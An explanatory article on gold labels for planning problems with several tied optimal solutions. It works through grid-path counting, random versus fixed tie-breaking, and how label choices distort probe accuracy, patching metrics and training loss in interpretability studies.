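# Gold labels for planning problems with several optimal solutions, and their effect on interpretability results

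## What is a gold label, and why can a planning problem have several?

In machine learning, a gold label is the answer that a dataset records as correct for a problem. The label for a photograph might be the word "cat", and the label for a maze might be the list of moves in the shortest route to the exit. Researchers use gold labels to train and grade models. Those who study what happens inside a model also need them, because it is hard to find the part of a network that produces the right answer without first knowing what the right answer is. But in mazes and many other planning problems, several answers can be equally good, and a gold label may record only one of them.

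The models are mostly language models, which are neural networks that output text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers either prompt a general-purpose model with a puzzle or train a small network from scratch on puzzles alone. Nearly all the models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has its own long list of numbers, called activations.

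### States, actions, costs and plans

Automated planning is the branch of computer science that deals with finding sequences of actions. *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a common version of the field's formal definitions. A state gives a value to each of a fixed set of variables, such as a robot's position and whether a door is open. An action has a precondition, which determines the states that allow it, an effect, which changes some of the variables, and a cost, which may be zero but not negative. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. A problem can therefore have several optimal plans, because two or more plans can tie for the lowest cost.

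Much of the interpretability work uses grid worlds, where an agent moves between cells on a rectangular board. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, model them in the usual way: the cells are the states, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. If every move carries a penalty of 1, the optimal plans are the shortest paths. A state can also include more than the agent's position. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put a key and a locked door on a 9 × 9 grid. Only 39 cells are walkable, but the problem has 142 states, because standing on a cell with the key is a different state from standing there without it. The best next move may also differ between the two.

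A solver is a program that computes an optimal plan. On a grid, the simplest solver is breadth-first search, which visits all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. A* search usually reaches the goal with less work. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it from the start and an estimate of the steps remaining. *Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) ​uses the Manhattan distance as the estimate for its mazes, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. Solvers of this sort guarantee that the plan they return is optimal, but when several plans tie, the choice between them can depend on incidental details such as the order in which the program lists a cell's neighbours.

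### Known answers and the search for a mechanism

Synthetic problems suit interpretability research because the researcher controls them fully. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues point out in *Spectral Journey* (2025) that a model can score well on a public benchmark by recall rather than planning, since its training text may already contain the test problems. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch to output shortest paths in graphs (sets of nodes with edges between them) of 3 to 10 nodes. Because they knew every graph and every shortest path, they could look for internal quantities that track the graph's structure. They found that the distances between the model's internal vectors for edges correlate with a standard mathematical measure of how far apart the edges are. They also found attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that pick out the edges at the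 current node and at the target. They used these findings to write a path-finding algorithm that has no neural network. It solved 99.32% of the test problems, compared with 99.42% for the model.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking the Future* that an everyday task such as planning a meal has no standard answer to measure against. They chose Blocksworld instead, a puzzle that involves turning one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. Earlier Blocksworld benchmarks ran a model's plan and checked whether it reached the goal, which requires no recorded answer. Men and colleagues had to build a new dataset of optimal plans because interpretability methods, in their words, "require gold labels". For example, one of their methods scores each connection between tokens by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures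 how far the model's output is from the recorded answer, so a different recorded answer would change the gradient and could change the apparent flow of information.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information out of a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many problems, stores the activations at a chosen layer and token, labels each stored vector, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights and turns the results into a prediction. If it predicts well on problems outside its training set, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. Men and colleagues used probes to look for future moves. At the first step of a six-step plan, a probe on one of their models could predict the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51. Good accuracy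 does not show that the model uses the information. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained linear probes to predict the distance that would remain to the goal after each of the four possible moves on a grid. Depending on the model, in 34.2% to 58.3% of the states the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a given activation. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, runs the model on the first, and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing one activation with its stored counterpart. If the output shifts towards the first prompt's answer, that activation carries something the model relies on. The shift is usually measured by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score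 that the model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference is the logit of the first prompt's gold label minus the logit of the second's. Suppose the goal lies two columns to the right in the first prompt and two rows down in the second, so the gold labels are "right" and "down". If the logit difference is +4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second without patching, a patch that raises the second figure to +2 restores 6 of the 8 points between them, or 75% of the effect.

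### Where ties come from

Some ties come from geometry. Arghal and colleagues reflect, rotate and transpose their grids. Each operation preserves the length of the optimal path, and applying it to the optimal policy for the old grid gives the optimal policy for the new one. If a reflection leaves the walls, the start and the goal in place, it turns every optimal plan into an optimal plan for the same problem, and the two plans differ unless the first is its own mirror image. For example, when a wall stands squarely between the agent and the goal, the detour above it can be exactly as long as the one below.

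Independent actions are a second source of multiple optimal plans. If a plan needs n actions that do not affect one another, and nothing else fixes their order, then all n! orderings are plans of the same cost (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). That makes 6 plans for three actions, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Often the order is only partly free. In a small example from Katz and colleagues, action 1 must come before action 2, but action 3 can happen at any time, so three of the six orderings are valid plans. Benchmark problems can have huge numbers of such variants. Katz and colleagues computed the optimal plans for tasks from past planning competitions and counted two plans as the same if they used the same actions and kept a few selected actions in the same order. In the most extreme case, this reduced about 4 million optimal plans to 8.

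A problem can also have several optimal plans because some of its objects are interchangeable. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) gives the example of Gripper, a competition benchmark in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The balls are identical, so an optimal plan stays optimal if ball 1 and ball 2 swap roles throughout. There are k! ways to permute the names of k interchangeable objects, although swapping objects that the plan never uses doesn't change the plan. Interchangeability is easy to confuse with independence, and *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* (2011) distinguishes them using an example with three objects, A1, A2 and B. A plan can use either A1 or A2 because they are alike, and the actions on B can come before or after the others because B is independent of both.

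Renaming objects creates a tie only when it gives back the original problem, as when two identical balls in the same room swap names. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a way to train a planning transformer on pairs of problems that differ only in the names of their objects. The two problems are different prompts, each with its own correspondingly renamed plan, so these plans are not tied.

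Ties can also arise by chance, as when two routes through an irregular graph have the same number of edges despite having no symmetry between them. Cohen and colleagues had enough problems with several shortest paths in their test set to group them by the number of paths, from two to seven.

### An open grid

The simplest useful example is a grid without walls. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and the goal lies a columns to the right and b rows down. Every shortest path consists of a moves right and b moves down, in some order. A path is therefore fixed once one has chosen which a of the a + b moves go right, and the number of shortest paths is

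C(a+b, a) = (a+b)! / (a! × b!).

This gives 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 for a goal two columns and two rows away. With R for right and D for down, the six paths are RRDD, RDRD, RDDR, DRRD, DRDR and DDRR. *Symmetry-Based Search Space Reduction For Grid Maps* (2011) defines two paths as symmetric if they share a start and a goal and one is a reordering of the other's moves, so all the shortest paths on an open grid are symmetric to one another. The three-action example from Katz and colleagues has the same structure as a goal two columns right and one row down. Actions 1 and 2 correspond to the two moves right, and action 3 can go anywhere in the order, like the move down.

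The number of shortest paths grows quickly with distance. Baum (2025), in *Jump Point Search Pathfinding in 4-connected Grids*, gives the example of a target four columns and four rows away, for which the formula gives 70 paths. Between opposite corners of a 10 × 10 board there are 48,620. Exploring many versions of the same route slows a search, so Baum uses a rule that prefers horizontal moves to vertical ones. On an open map, this rule leaves exactly one path to each target. Dataset builders can use the same kind of rule to choose a label.

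A shortest path on the open grid is unique only if a or b is 0, that is, if the goal lies in the agent's own row or column. To see how rare this is, let a and b each take any value from 0 to n − 1, leaving out the case where both are 0 and the agent already stands on the goal. There are n² − 1 such problems, one for each possible goal cell on an n × n board. Of these, 2(n − 1) have a or b equal to 0. Dividing one by the other gives

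2(n − 1) / (n² − 1) = 2/(n + 1).

On a 5 × 5 board, a third of the problems have a unique solution. The share is 2/11, or about 18%, on a 10 × 10 board and under 10% on a 20 × 20 board. In each of these problems, the solution is a straight line. Walls change the figures because they block some of the tied routes. A maze without loops has only one route between any two cells.

A tie between plans also differs from a tie between actions. When the goal is two columns and two rows away, either first move is optimal, but only one move is optimal once the agent reaches the goal's row or column. The path RRDD has two steps at which either move is optimal, while RDRD has three. The six shortest paths contain 24 steps in total, and both moves are optimal at 16 of them. If all six paths appeared equally often in a dataset that stores one label per step, two thirds of its entries for this problem would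 have two correct answers.

### Counting optimal plans

No simple formula gives the number of optimal plans on grids with walls, or on graphs in general, but a short algorithm can compute it. The algorithm makes one pass outwards from the goal to measure distances and a second pass to count the plans. For problems where an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions, it works as follows.

1. Give the goal the distance 0. Then run breadth-first search backwards from the goal: every state from which one action reaches the goal gets distance 1, every remaining state from which one action reaches a state at distance 1 gets distance 2, and so on. Call the distance of a state D(s).
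2. In each state, keep the actions that lead to a state exactly one step closer, at distance D(s) − 1. These form the optimal-action set, the set of all actions that begin some optimal plan from that state.
3. Give the goal the count 1. Go through the other states in order of increasing distance, and set the count N(s) of each state to the sum of the counts of the states that its optimal actions lead to.

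Okcu and colleagues use an equivalent formula, defining the optimal-action set as the actions a that minimise D(T(s, a)), where T(s, a) is the state reached by taking action a in state s. On the open grid, the third step fills in the following table.

| Rows still to go | 0 columns to go | 1 column to go | 2 columns to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each entry away from the edges is the sum of the entries to its left and above it, because the last move into that cell is either right or down. The 6 in the corner matches the formula. The work grows with the number of states and actions, not with the number of plans, so the program can count millions of plans without listing them.

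The optimal plan from state s is unique exactly when N(s) = 1. Checking only the first move is not enough, because an agent in a corridor may have a single optimal action now but many equally good routes once it enters the room at the end.

Where actions have different positive costs, the same method works with two changes. Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the lowest-cost route found so far, replaces breadth-first search, and an action is optimal if its cost plus the next state's distance equals D(s). Zero-cost actions can break the method. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out that a cycle of zero-cost actions can make the number of optimal plans infinite, since the agent can go round it any number of times.

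### Two meanings of "uniform"

Someone who wants to treat tied answers equally might draw the label uniformly at random. "Uniformly at random" can mean two things, and each produces a different dataset.

If the goal is two columns right and one row down from the start, the optimal plans are RRD, RDR and DRR. Under the first reading, "uniform over plans", each plan has probability 1/3. Two of them begin with a move right, so the first label is "right" with probability 2/3. Under the second reading, "uniform over actions", the program builds a plan step by step, choosing with equal probability wherever two actions are optimal. The first label is then "right" with probability 1/2. After "down", the rest of the route is forced, so DRR has probability 1/2. After "right", both actions are still optimal, so RRD and RDR have probability 1/4 each.

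The gap widens as the goal moves away from the diagonal. For a goal a columns right and b rows down, the first move goes right with probability a/(a + b) under "uniform over plans" and 1/2 under "uniform over actions". When the goal is nine columns right and one row down, the first probability is 9/10.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes the same difference in models of taxi drivers' routes. In its example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that gives equal plans equal probability assigns 1/3 to each path. A model that divides probability among the actions at each junction assigns 50% to the path that branches off alone and 25% to each of the other two. This second model has label bias, meaning that a path loses probability at each junction where there are other good options.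 The paper's method avoids this by summing over all paths, working backwards from the end, and choosing each action in proportion to the total for the paths that follow it. In the grid example, that total is the count N from the algorithm above, so a program can sample plans uniformly by choosing each optimal action with probability N(next state)/N(current state).

Randomising the solver may not produce either distribution. Lehnert and colleagues generated one of their datasets with a version of A* that breaks ties randomly. A search of this kind could pick at random among equally promising cells and keep the first route it finds to each. Working through the cases by hand for the goal two right and one down, on a board just large enough to hold the problem, gives RRD and DRR a probability of 3/8 each and RDR a probability of 1/4. The first label is therefore "right" 5/8 of the time, which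 is between the other two figures.

The difference matters when comparing a model with a reference distribution. Arghal and colleagues define their optimal policy as uniform over the optimal actions, and one of their measures is the divergence between this policy and how often a model chooses each move. A model that picked evenly among the three plans above would go right two times in three, so it would diverge somewhat from the reference even though every plan it produced was optimal.

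### Where the choice of label acts

A gold label can enter an interpretability study at five separate places.

1. It can decide which problems the study contains. A builder may discard problems with ties, or use a generator that never makes any, like the one behind the depth-first mazes of Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*.
2. It can serve as the training target, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. This place drops out when the researcher studies a general-purpose model as it comes, as Luo, Arghal and Okcu and their colleagues all do.
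3. It sets the behavioural score. A model that answers DRR where the dataset says RRD fails an exact comparison and passes a test that accepts any shortest path.
4. It can be the probe's target. The classifier learns to predict whatever the researcher pairs with the activations, which may be the solver's answer or an executed-plan label, that is, a label taken from what the model itself goes on to do. In one of their experiments, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same small model to the same activations with each kind of label. It reached a test accuracy of 45.4% with the agent's own actions and 96.0% with optimal actions from A*.
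5. It fixes the patching metric. The logit difference needs one answer to count as right and another to count as wrong, and in a tied state the "wrong" one may be optimal too.

Dataset builders can handle ties in three ways. They can record one optimal plan per problem, chosen either by a fixed rule such as "right before down" (canonical tie-breaking) or by chance (random tie-breaking). They can keep or generate only problems that have exactly one optimal plan (a unique-optimum restriction). Or they can list every optimal answer in a set-valued label and accept any of them.

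A study can use different treatments at the five places. Cohen and colleagues record one shortest path for each training sample, but they score the model by adding up the probabilities it gives to all the shortest paths. Men and colleagues put one of several optimal plans into their training set and tested only on problems with a single optimal plan. The choice among tied plans could therefore influence what the model learned, but the test problems contained no ties that would reveal that influence.

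## What do a model and a probe learn when each problem is labelled with one of its optimal plans?

A dataset that stores one optimal plan per problem needs a way to choose it from what may be thousands. Canonical tie-breaking uses a fixed rule, so the same problem always gets the same label and a model can learn to predict it exactly. With random tie-breaking, part of the label depends on chance, and no model can predict that part. In probe results, a fixed rule can make a model look as if it plans ahead when it does not, while random choice can make a capable planner look poor.

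### Where fixed rules come from

Someone building a dataset may never choose a tie-breaking rule, because the solver already has one. Breadth-first search takes a cell's neighbours in the order the program lists them, and it usually keeps only the first route it finds to each cell. Suppose the order is right, down, left, up, and the goal is one column right and one row down from the start. A search from the start visits the cell on the right first, reaches the goal through it and returns RD. A search from the goal back to the start, using the same order, tries left before up, so it reaches the start through the cell below it and the plan is DR.

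A*'s choice among optimal plans depends even more on the implementation. On an open grid, each step toward the goal adds one to the steps taken and subtracts one from the remaining Manhattan distance. All cells in the rectangle between the start and the goal therefore have the same sum, and A* ranks them equally. The plan it returns depends on how the program stores and retrieves these tied cells.

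A tie-breaking rule can also depend on the names of nodes or objects. A solver that goes through nodes in numerical order may return a route through node 3 rather than an equally short one through node 7, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

A single fixed label can also affect training. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, train small networks to solve puzzles by refining an answer over many passes. They note that when a puzzle has several valid solutions, pushing every attempt towards the same target can discourage other correct answers.

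### One bit is enough on an open grid

Suppose the goal is *a* columns to the right of the agent and *b* rows below it on an open grid. The rule "right before down" gives a plan of *a* moves right followed by *b* moves down. The first label is "right" whenever *a* > 0, and "down" only when the goal is in the agent's column (*a* = 0).

To predict this label, a probe needs only one bit of information, which is whether the goal is further right. If that bit is easy to read from the activations, the probe scores 100%. The prompt gives the positions of the agent and the goal, so a model could represent this bit without having compared any routes, and the perfect score is therefore not evidence of planning.

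Always answering "right" also does well. If the agent starts in the top-left corner of an n × n board and the goal is equally likely to be in any other cell, then n(n − 1) of the n² − 1 problems have a > 0. The answer "right" is therefore correct in n/(n + 1) of them, which is 83% on a 5 × 5 board and 91% on a 10 × 10 board.

The later moves are no harder to predict, because move number i is "right" if i is at most a, the number of columns to the right, and "down" for the rest of the plan. When the goal is two columns right and two rows down, the third and fourth moves are always "down". A researcher might train a separate probe for each future step, as Men and colleagues did in Blocksworld, and decode the whole plan from the activations before the model has output its first move. The probes could produce that result even if the activations encoded only the number of columns and rows still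 to go.

Walls make the shortcut less reliable. If a wall blocks the cell to the right of the start, the label can be "down" even though the goal lies further right, and the one-bit probe fails. In a maze with many walls, the tie-breaking rule matters only in states with several optimal moves, and a probe has to identify those moves before it can apply the rule. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of planning when a simple feature of the prompt would often predict the same label.

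### Models that learned the rule and models that never saw it

When a model is trained on labels from a fixed rule, the rule becomes part of its mechanism. On the open grid, a model trained under "right before down" can compare its own column with the goal's and move right until they match, ignoring the rows until then. A researcher who finds this comparison inside the network has described that network correctly, but can't conclude that transformers in general find shortest paths by dealing with columns first, since a model trained under "down before right" might deal with rows first.

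A general-purpose model, or one that trained on other labels, breaks ties in its own way. The solver's labels then count some of its optimal choices as errors. To see how large the effect is, suppose that a share t of the problems has exactly two optimal first moves and that the others have one. Suppose also that the model always picks an optimal move, and that a probe reads the model's choice perfectly. The probe's answer matches the label on every untied problem, which contributes 1 − t to its score. Its score on the tied problems depends on the labels:

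- If a fair coin chose each label, the probe matches half of them, and its total score is (1 − t) + t/2 = 1 − t/2.
- If a fixed rule always picks the move that the model rejects, the probe matches none of them and scores 1 − t.
- If the model happens to follow the same rule as the solver, the probe scores 100%.

If a share t of the cases are ties and the model picks the rule's move in a share q of them, a flawless probe scores 1 − t(1 − q) against the rule's labels. With t = 40% and ties between two moves, it scores 80% against random labels and anything from 60% to 100% against a fixed rule. That range depends only on which optimal move the model picks in ties, which has no bearing on how well it plans. If the ties are between k moves, the score against random labels is 1 − t(1 − 1/k).

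On the open grid, a first move is tied when a and b are both positive, so t = (n − 1)/(n + 1). This gives the following scores.

| Board | Tied problems (t) | Perfect readout, random labels (1 − t/2) | Perfect readout, opposed fixed rule (1 − t) | Always answering "right", labels from "right before down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| 10 × 10 | 82% | 59% | 18% | 91% |
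| 20 × 20 | 90% | 55% | 10% | 95% |

Consider a model that always goes down first where it can. On a 10 × 10 board with "right before down" labels, a perfect readout of this model's choices scores 18%, while a constant guess scores 91%. The model is optimal on every board, but the score in the random-label column drops from 67% to 55% as the board grows, which misleadingly suggests that the model struggles with larger problems.

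No probe can be expected to beat 1 − t/2 on new problems with random labels, because nothing in a model's activations can predict a fresh coin flip. With opposed labels, the limit of 1 − t applies only to a probe that faithfully reads out the model's choice. A probe trained on these labels can learn to apply the solver's rule itself, using the goal's position, and reach 100%. Its accuracy would then show that the activations contain enough information to work out the solver's answer, even though the model answers differently on every tied problem.

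The first ceiling also depends on a fair coin choosing the label when moves tie. If the builder instead draws uniformly over plans, the first move is "right" with probability a/(a + b), and a probe can score higher by guessing the direction with further to go. On a 3 × 3 board, half the problems are tied. A fair coin caps accuracy at 75%, and drawing uniformly over plans raises the cap to 79%. The probe gains the extra four points by comparing a with b, which an agent doesn't need to do to find an optimal move.

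### Searchformer's two datasets

Lehnert and colleagues used both kinds of label in their 2024 work on Searchformer, a transformer trained to imitate A* and then to search in fewer steps. They generated mazes by turning 30% to 50% of the cells into walls and choosing a start and a goal at random, and kept a maze if its shortest path was at least as long as the maze's width or height. They compared solution-only models, which output just the plan, with search-augmented models, which output a trace of A*'s search and then the plan. The trace lists each cell when A* adds it to its list of candidates and again when A* selects it for exploration.

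For the deterministic dataset, A* ordered neighbouring cells and broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had exactly one trace and one plan. Lehnert and colleagues graded these models by exact match, which required every token to match A*'s output. For the non-deterministic dataset, A* shuffled the neighbours and broke ties at random. Since several answers were now correct, they sampled 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained an optimal plan, regardless of the trace. They call this the any-optimal-64 criterion.

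On the deterministic data, search-augmented models reproduced the entire output for more than 90% of the test mazes, although the traces ran to thousands of tokens. They had therefore learned A*'s tie-breaking along with its search. Solution-only models did much worse with 100,000 or fewer training sequences. On the non-deterministic data, search-augmented models again did better, but both types scored higher than on the deterministic data.

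The higher scores do not mean that random labels produce better planners, because any-optimal-64 is easier to satisfy, as the paper points out. A model that finds an optimal plan in only 5% of its attempts would pass on 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, of the mazes if its attempts were independent. Exact match, by contrast, can understate how well a model plans. A solution-only model that always outputs an optimal plan, but picks evenly between two on half of the mazes, would score 75% on exact match and 100% on any-optimal-64.

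Exact match may penalize solution-only models more than search-augmented ones. The trace records the cell A* selected at each step, so it determines which of the tied plans follows. Without a trace, a solution-only model has to predict how A* broke the ties. Some of its errors on the deterministic data could therefore be optimal plans that A* did not return. But ties cannot fully explain the gap, because the search-augmented models also scored higher under any-optimal-64, which counts every optimal plan as correct.

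For Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks, Lehnert and colleagues used only random tie-breaking. On 200 test puzzles, models with 45 million parameters found an optimal plan for 86.8% when trained without traces and 90.8% when trained with them. The researchers then sampled 32 answers from the search-augmented model for each training puzzle. The shortest answer replaced the original label if it contained an optimal plan and was shorter than that label. After three rounds, Searchformer solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally, and its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. The procedure also changed how ties are broken, because the new labels favour the optimal plan that the model reached with the shortest trace, rather than following the solver's random choice.

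### What random draws teach

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. Suppose that several answers to a problem tie and that the builder's procedure picks answer y with probability q(y). If the model gives answer y the probability p(y), its average loss is

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

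H(q) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels' and equals 0 only when the two match. Only the second term depends on the model, so training can at best make the model reproduce the distribution from which the builder drew the labels. This is why Lehnert and colleagues expected their search-augmented model to approximate the probabilities with which random A* generates its traces.

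The remaining loss is H(q), which equals log k when k answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, that is 0.69 for two answers and 1.79 for the six shortest paths to a goal two columns and two rows away. The 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners of a 10 × 10 board give a loss of 10.8 for the whole plan, or an average of 0.6 for each of the 18 moves. A model whose training loss levels off at such a value may have nothing left to learn about the task.

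Cross-entropy also penalises a model for committing to one optimal plan. If a problem has two equally likely labels and the model gives one of them a probability of 99%, its average loss is 2.31, more than three times the minimum, even though the plan it favours is optimal. Training therefore pushes the model to keep both plans likely until it outputs a move. It can do this without ever settling on a complete plan, because each step only requires the probabilities of the next move given the moves already made.

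In a study of look-ahead, labels drawn at random from the optimal plans have the opposite effect to labels chosen by a fixed rule. When the goal is two columns right and two rows down, the fourth move is always "down" under the rule "right before down", so a probe can predict it even if the model does no planning. If labels are drawn uniformly over the optimal plans, the fourth move is "right" half the time and "down" half the time, so a probe scores 50% even if the model encodes every optimal route. Lehnert and colleagues trained models on both kinds of data but compared only their outputs, so this contrast between probes is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment on activations.

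Training the probe to predict the model's own moves would not always help. If the model gives two moves 50% each and a program samples one, the choice happens after the model's last layer has run, so no earlier activation contains it. If the program always takes the most likely move instead, the activations do determine the choice, but the difference in probability that decides it may be tiny and unrelated to planning.

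How the builder picks a plan at random also affects what the model has to learn. If the builder chooses uniformly among tied moves at each step, the model only has to identify which moves are optimal. If the builder chooses uniformly among whole plans, reaching the lowest possible loss also requires estimating what share of the remaining optimal plans begins with each move. If a researcher later found something like path-counting inside the network, it would be a product of the sampling method, since an agent can follow a shortest path without knowing how many others there are.

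All this assumes that the model cannot memorise the randomly drawn labels. If the builder draws each label once and stores it, a large enough model that sees the same problem many times can memorise that label. Its training loss can then fall below H(q), although its loss on new problems cannot. Lehnert and colleagues trained their maze models for 400,000 steps on batches of 16 sequences, so each sequence in a training set of 50,000 appeared about 128 times. Drawing a fresh label at every pass would prevent this memorisation.

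### Fixed rules that the model cannot see

A label can come from a fixed rule and still look random to the model. Cohen and colleagues computed their shortest paths with NetworkX, a standard Python library for graphs. Each time they used a sample in training or testing, they randomly renumbered the nodes and shuffled the list of edges. If the original numbering or edge order had determined which path NetworkX returned, the prompt no longer contained that information.

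Their models spread probability over the tied paths, but very unevenly. In problems with two to seven shortest paths, the most probable path got more than 50% on average, and the others got smaller and smaller shares. With seven paths, an even spread would have given each about 14%. One possible explanation is that the original numbers were related to the structure of the graph, for example if well-connected nodes tended to come late in the numbering. The renumbering would not hide that structure, so the model could learn part of the rule from it. Another is that the model reacts to incidental details of each prompt. Cohen and colleagues left open whether choosing a new path at each pass through the data would change the pattern much.

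Names are a bigger problem in formal planning, where every object needs one. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* points out that eight objects and eight available names allow 8! = 40,320 versions of the same problem. The paper also shows how much a model can depend on names by testing the published version of PlanGPT, an earlier planning transformer. In the Visitall benchmark, an agent has to visit every cell of a grid, and each cell's name contains its coordinates. PlanGPT solved 93.8% of the test problems with these names and none after a random renaming. In Blocksworld, where names carry no such information, renaming only lowered its score from 99.55% to 99.36%. The Visitall result is not about ties, but it shows that a name-based rule would not be arbitrary there, because a solver that prefers the cell with the lowest name would in effect prefer a direction on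 the grid.

The paper's method chooses a state at random and draws one of its optimal plans uniformly at random, which the authors say helps to avoid a bias towards particular types of optimal plan. It then renames the objects and trains the model on pairs of renamed problems. A loss term penalises differences between the two copies in the model's attention scores and in part of its activations, to make the model less dependent on names.

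The labels depend on whether the builder shuffles the object names before or after solving the problem. Suppose a robot has to fetch two identical balls, and the solver always takes the one with the lower number first. If the builder shuffles the names after solving, either ball may come first in the label, and the model can do no better than chance at predicting which. If the builder shuffles them before solving, the lower-numbered ball always comes first, so the model can learn to predict the order from the names in the prompt.

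However, a model that ignored names completely could not learn that rule. Swapping the names of the two balls gives the same problem, so the model would have to assign the same probabilities as before. The swap also turns each tied plan into the other, so the two plans must have equal probability. The model's loss on this choice would therefore be at least log 2, even with perfectly consistent labels. The model in the paper only approximates this behaviour, because its training rewards insensitivity to names but does not guarantee it.

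### Averaging over many draws

A dataset builder can sample many solutions to each problem and store how often each choice occurred, instead of storing a single sample. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) did this in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, for networks that learn to imitate textbook algorithms on graphs. The standard benchmark in that field, CLRS, breaks ties by a fixed rule. It also gives edges real-valued lengths, so two paths almost never tie. Kujawa and colleagues restricted the lengths to 1, 2 and 3 to produce ties.

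The researchers studied Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest paths from one node to all the others, and depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph as far as it can before turning back. Both produce a tree, which the benchmark stores by recording each node's parent, the node from which the algorithm reached it. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times per graph with random tie-breaking and recorded how often each node had each parent. Using 50 or 100 runs barely changed these frequencies. They then trained the network to minimise the KL divergence between its predictions and the frequencies.

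One simple way to get a tree back is to take the most likely parent for each node. The next table shows how often this gave a correct tree, using either the recorded frequencies or the network's predictions. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, so the 64-node graphs test whether the network generalizes to much larger problems.

| Nodes | Bellman–Ford, recorded | Bellman–Ford, predicted | Depth-first search, recorded | Depth-first search, predicted |
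|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 61% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The "recorded" columns involve no neural network, so the failure of depth-first search at 16 nodes comes from the labels. Methods that sampled parents instead of taking the most likely one did little better, and the best of them recovered a correct depth-first tree from the recorded frequencies for 8% of the 16-node graphs.

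Kujawa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of three nodes, 0, 1 and 2, all connected to one another. Depth-first search from node 0 can visit node 1 and then node 2, which makes node 0 the parent of node 1 and node 1 the parent of node 2. It can also visit node 2 and then node 1, which makes node 0 the parent of node 2 and node 2 the parent of node 1. Across the two searches, node 0 is the parent of each other node half the time. But it is never the parent of both, because the search always reaches the last node from the second one. Drawing the two parents independently makes node 0 the parent of both a quarter of the time, and makes nodes 1 and 2 each other's parents another quarter of the time. Only half of the draws are valid, although every individual frequency is correct.

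Bellman–Ford avoids the problem because each node's parent can be chosen independently. A node u is a valid parent for node v if the shortest distance to u plus the length of the edge from u to v equals the shortest distance to v, regardless of which parents other nodes have. If edge lengths are positive, each step from a node to its parent also gets closer to the source, so any combination of valid parents gives a correct set of shortest paths.

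Whether moves sampled from the label frequencies of a grid problem always form an optimal plan depends on how the builder stores those frequencies. If the goal is one column right and one row down, the optimal plans are RD and DR. Frequencies stored by state always produce one of these plans, because after either first move only one optimal move is left. If the frequencies are stored by position in the plan, "right" has a frequency of one half at both steps, so independent draws produce RR or DD half the time, and neither reaches the goal. Separate probes for each future step have the same weakness when they train on optimal plans chosen at random, because each probe can be as accurate as possible while their combined predictions don't form a valid plan.

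### One shortest path or several

A training set can also include several optimal plans for the same problem as separate examples. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested whether this is a good use of limited data. They trained eight-layer transformers on random walks through several maps, so that the models learned the layouts, and then on shortest paths in one map with 2,000 nodes. Each prompt gives a start and an end, and the model answers with a series of compass directions. Any shortest path counts as correct.

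For a fixed number of training examples, the researchers varied the number of different shortest paths per pair of start and end points. When a pair had too few shortest paths, they used all of them and filled the remaining places with other pairs. With a small training set, success on unfamiliar maps was 94% with one path per pair and 82% with 32 paths per pair and correspondingly fewer pairs. The pattern was the same for every training set size.

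One label per problem therefore seems to be enough for a builder who only cares about performance. The experiment does not compare ways of choosing that label. Tong and colleagues specify how many paths each pair gets, but they give no rule for choosing among paths in their description of the data. The number of pairs also changes with the number of paths, so the lower score in the 32-path condition may be due more to missing problems than to conflicting answers. Because every shortest path counts as correct, the score cannot be used to tell whether the models learned a preferred direction.

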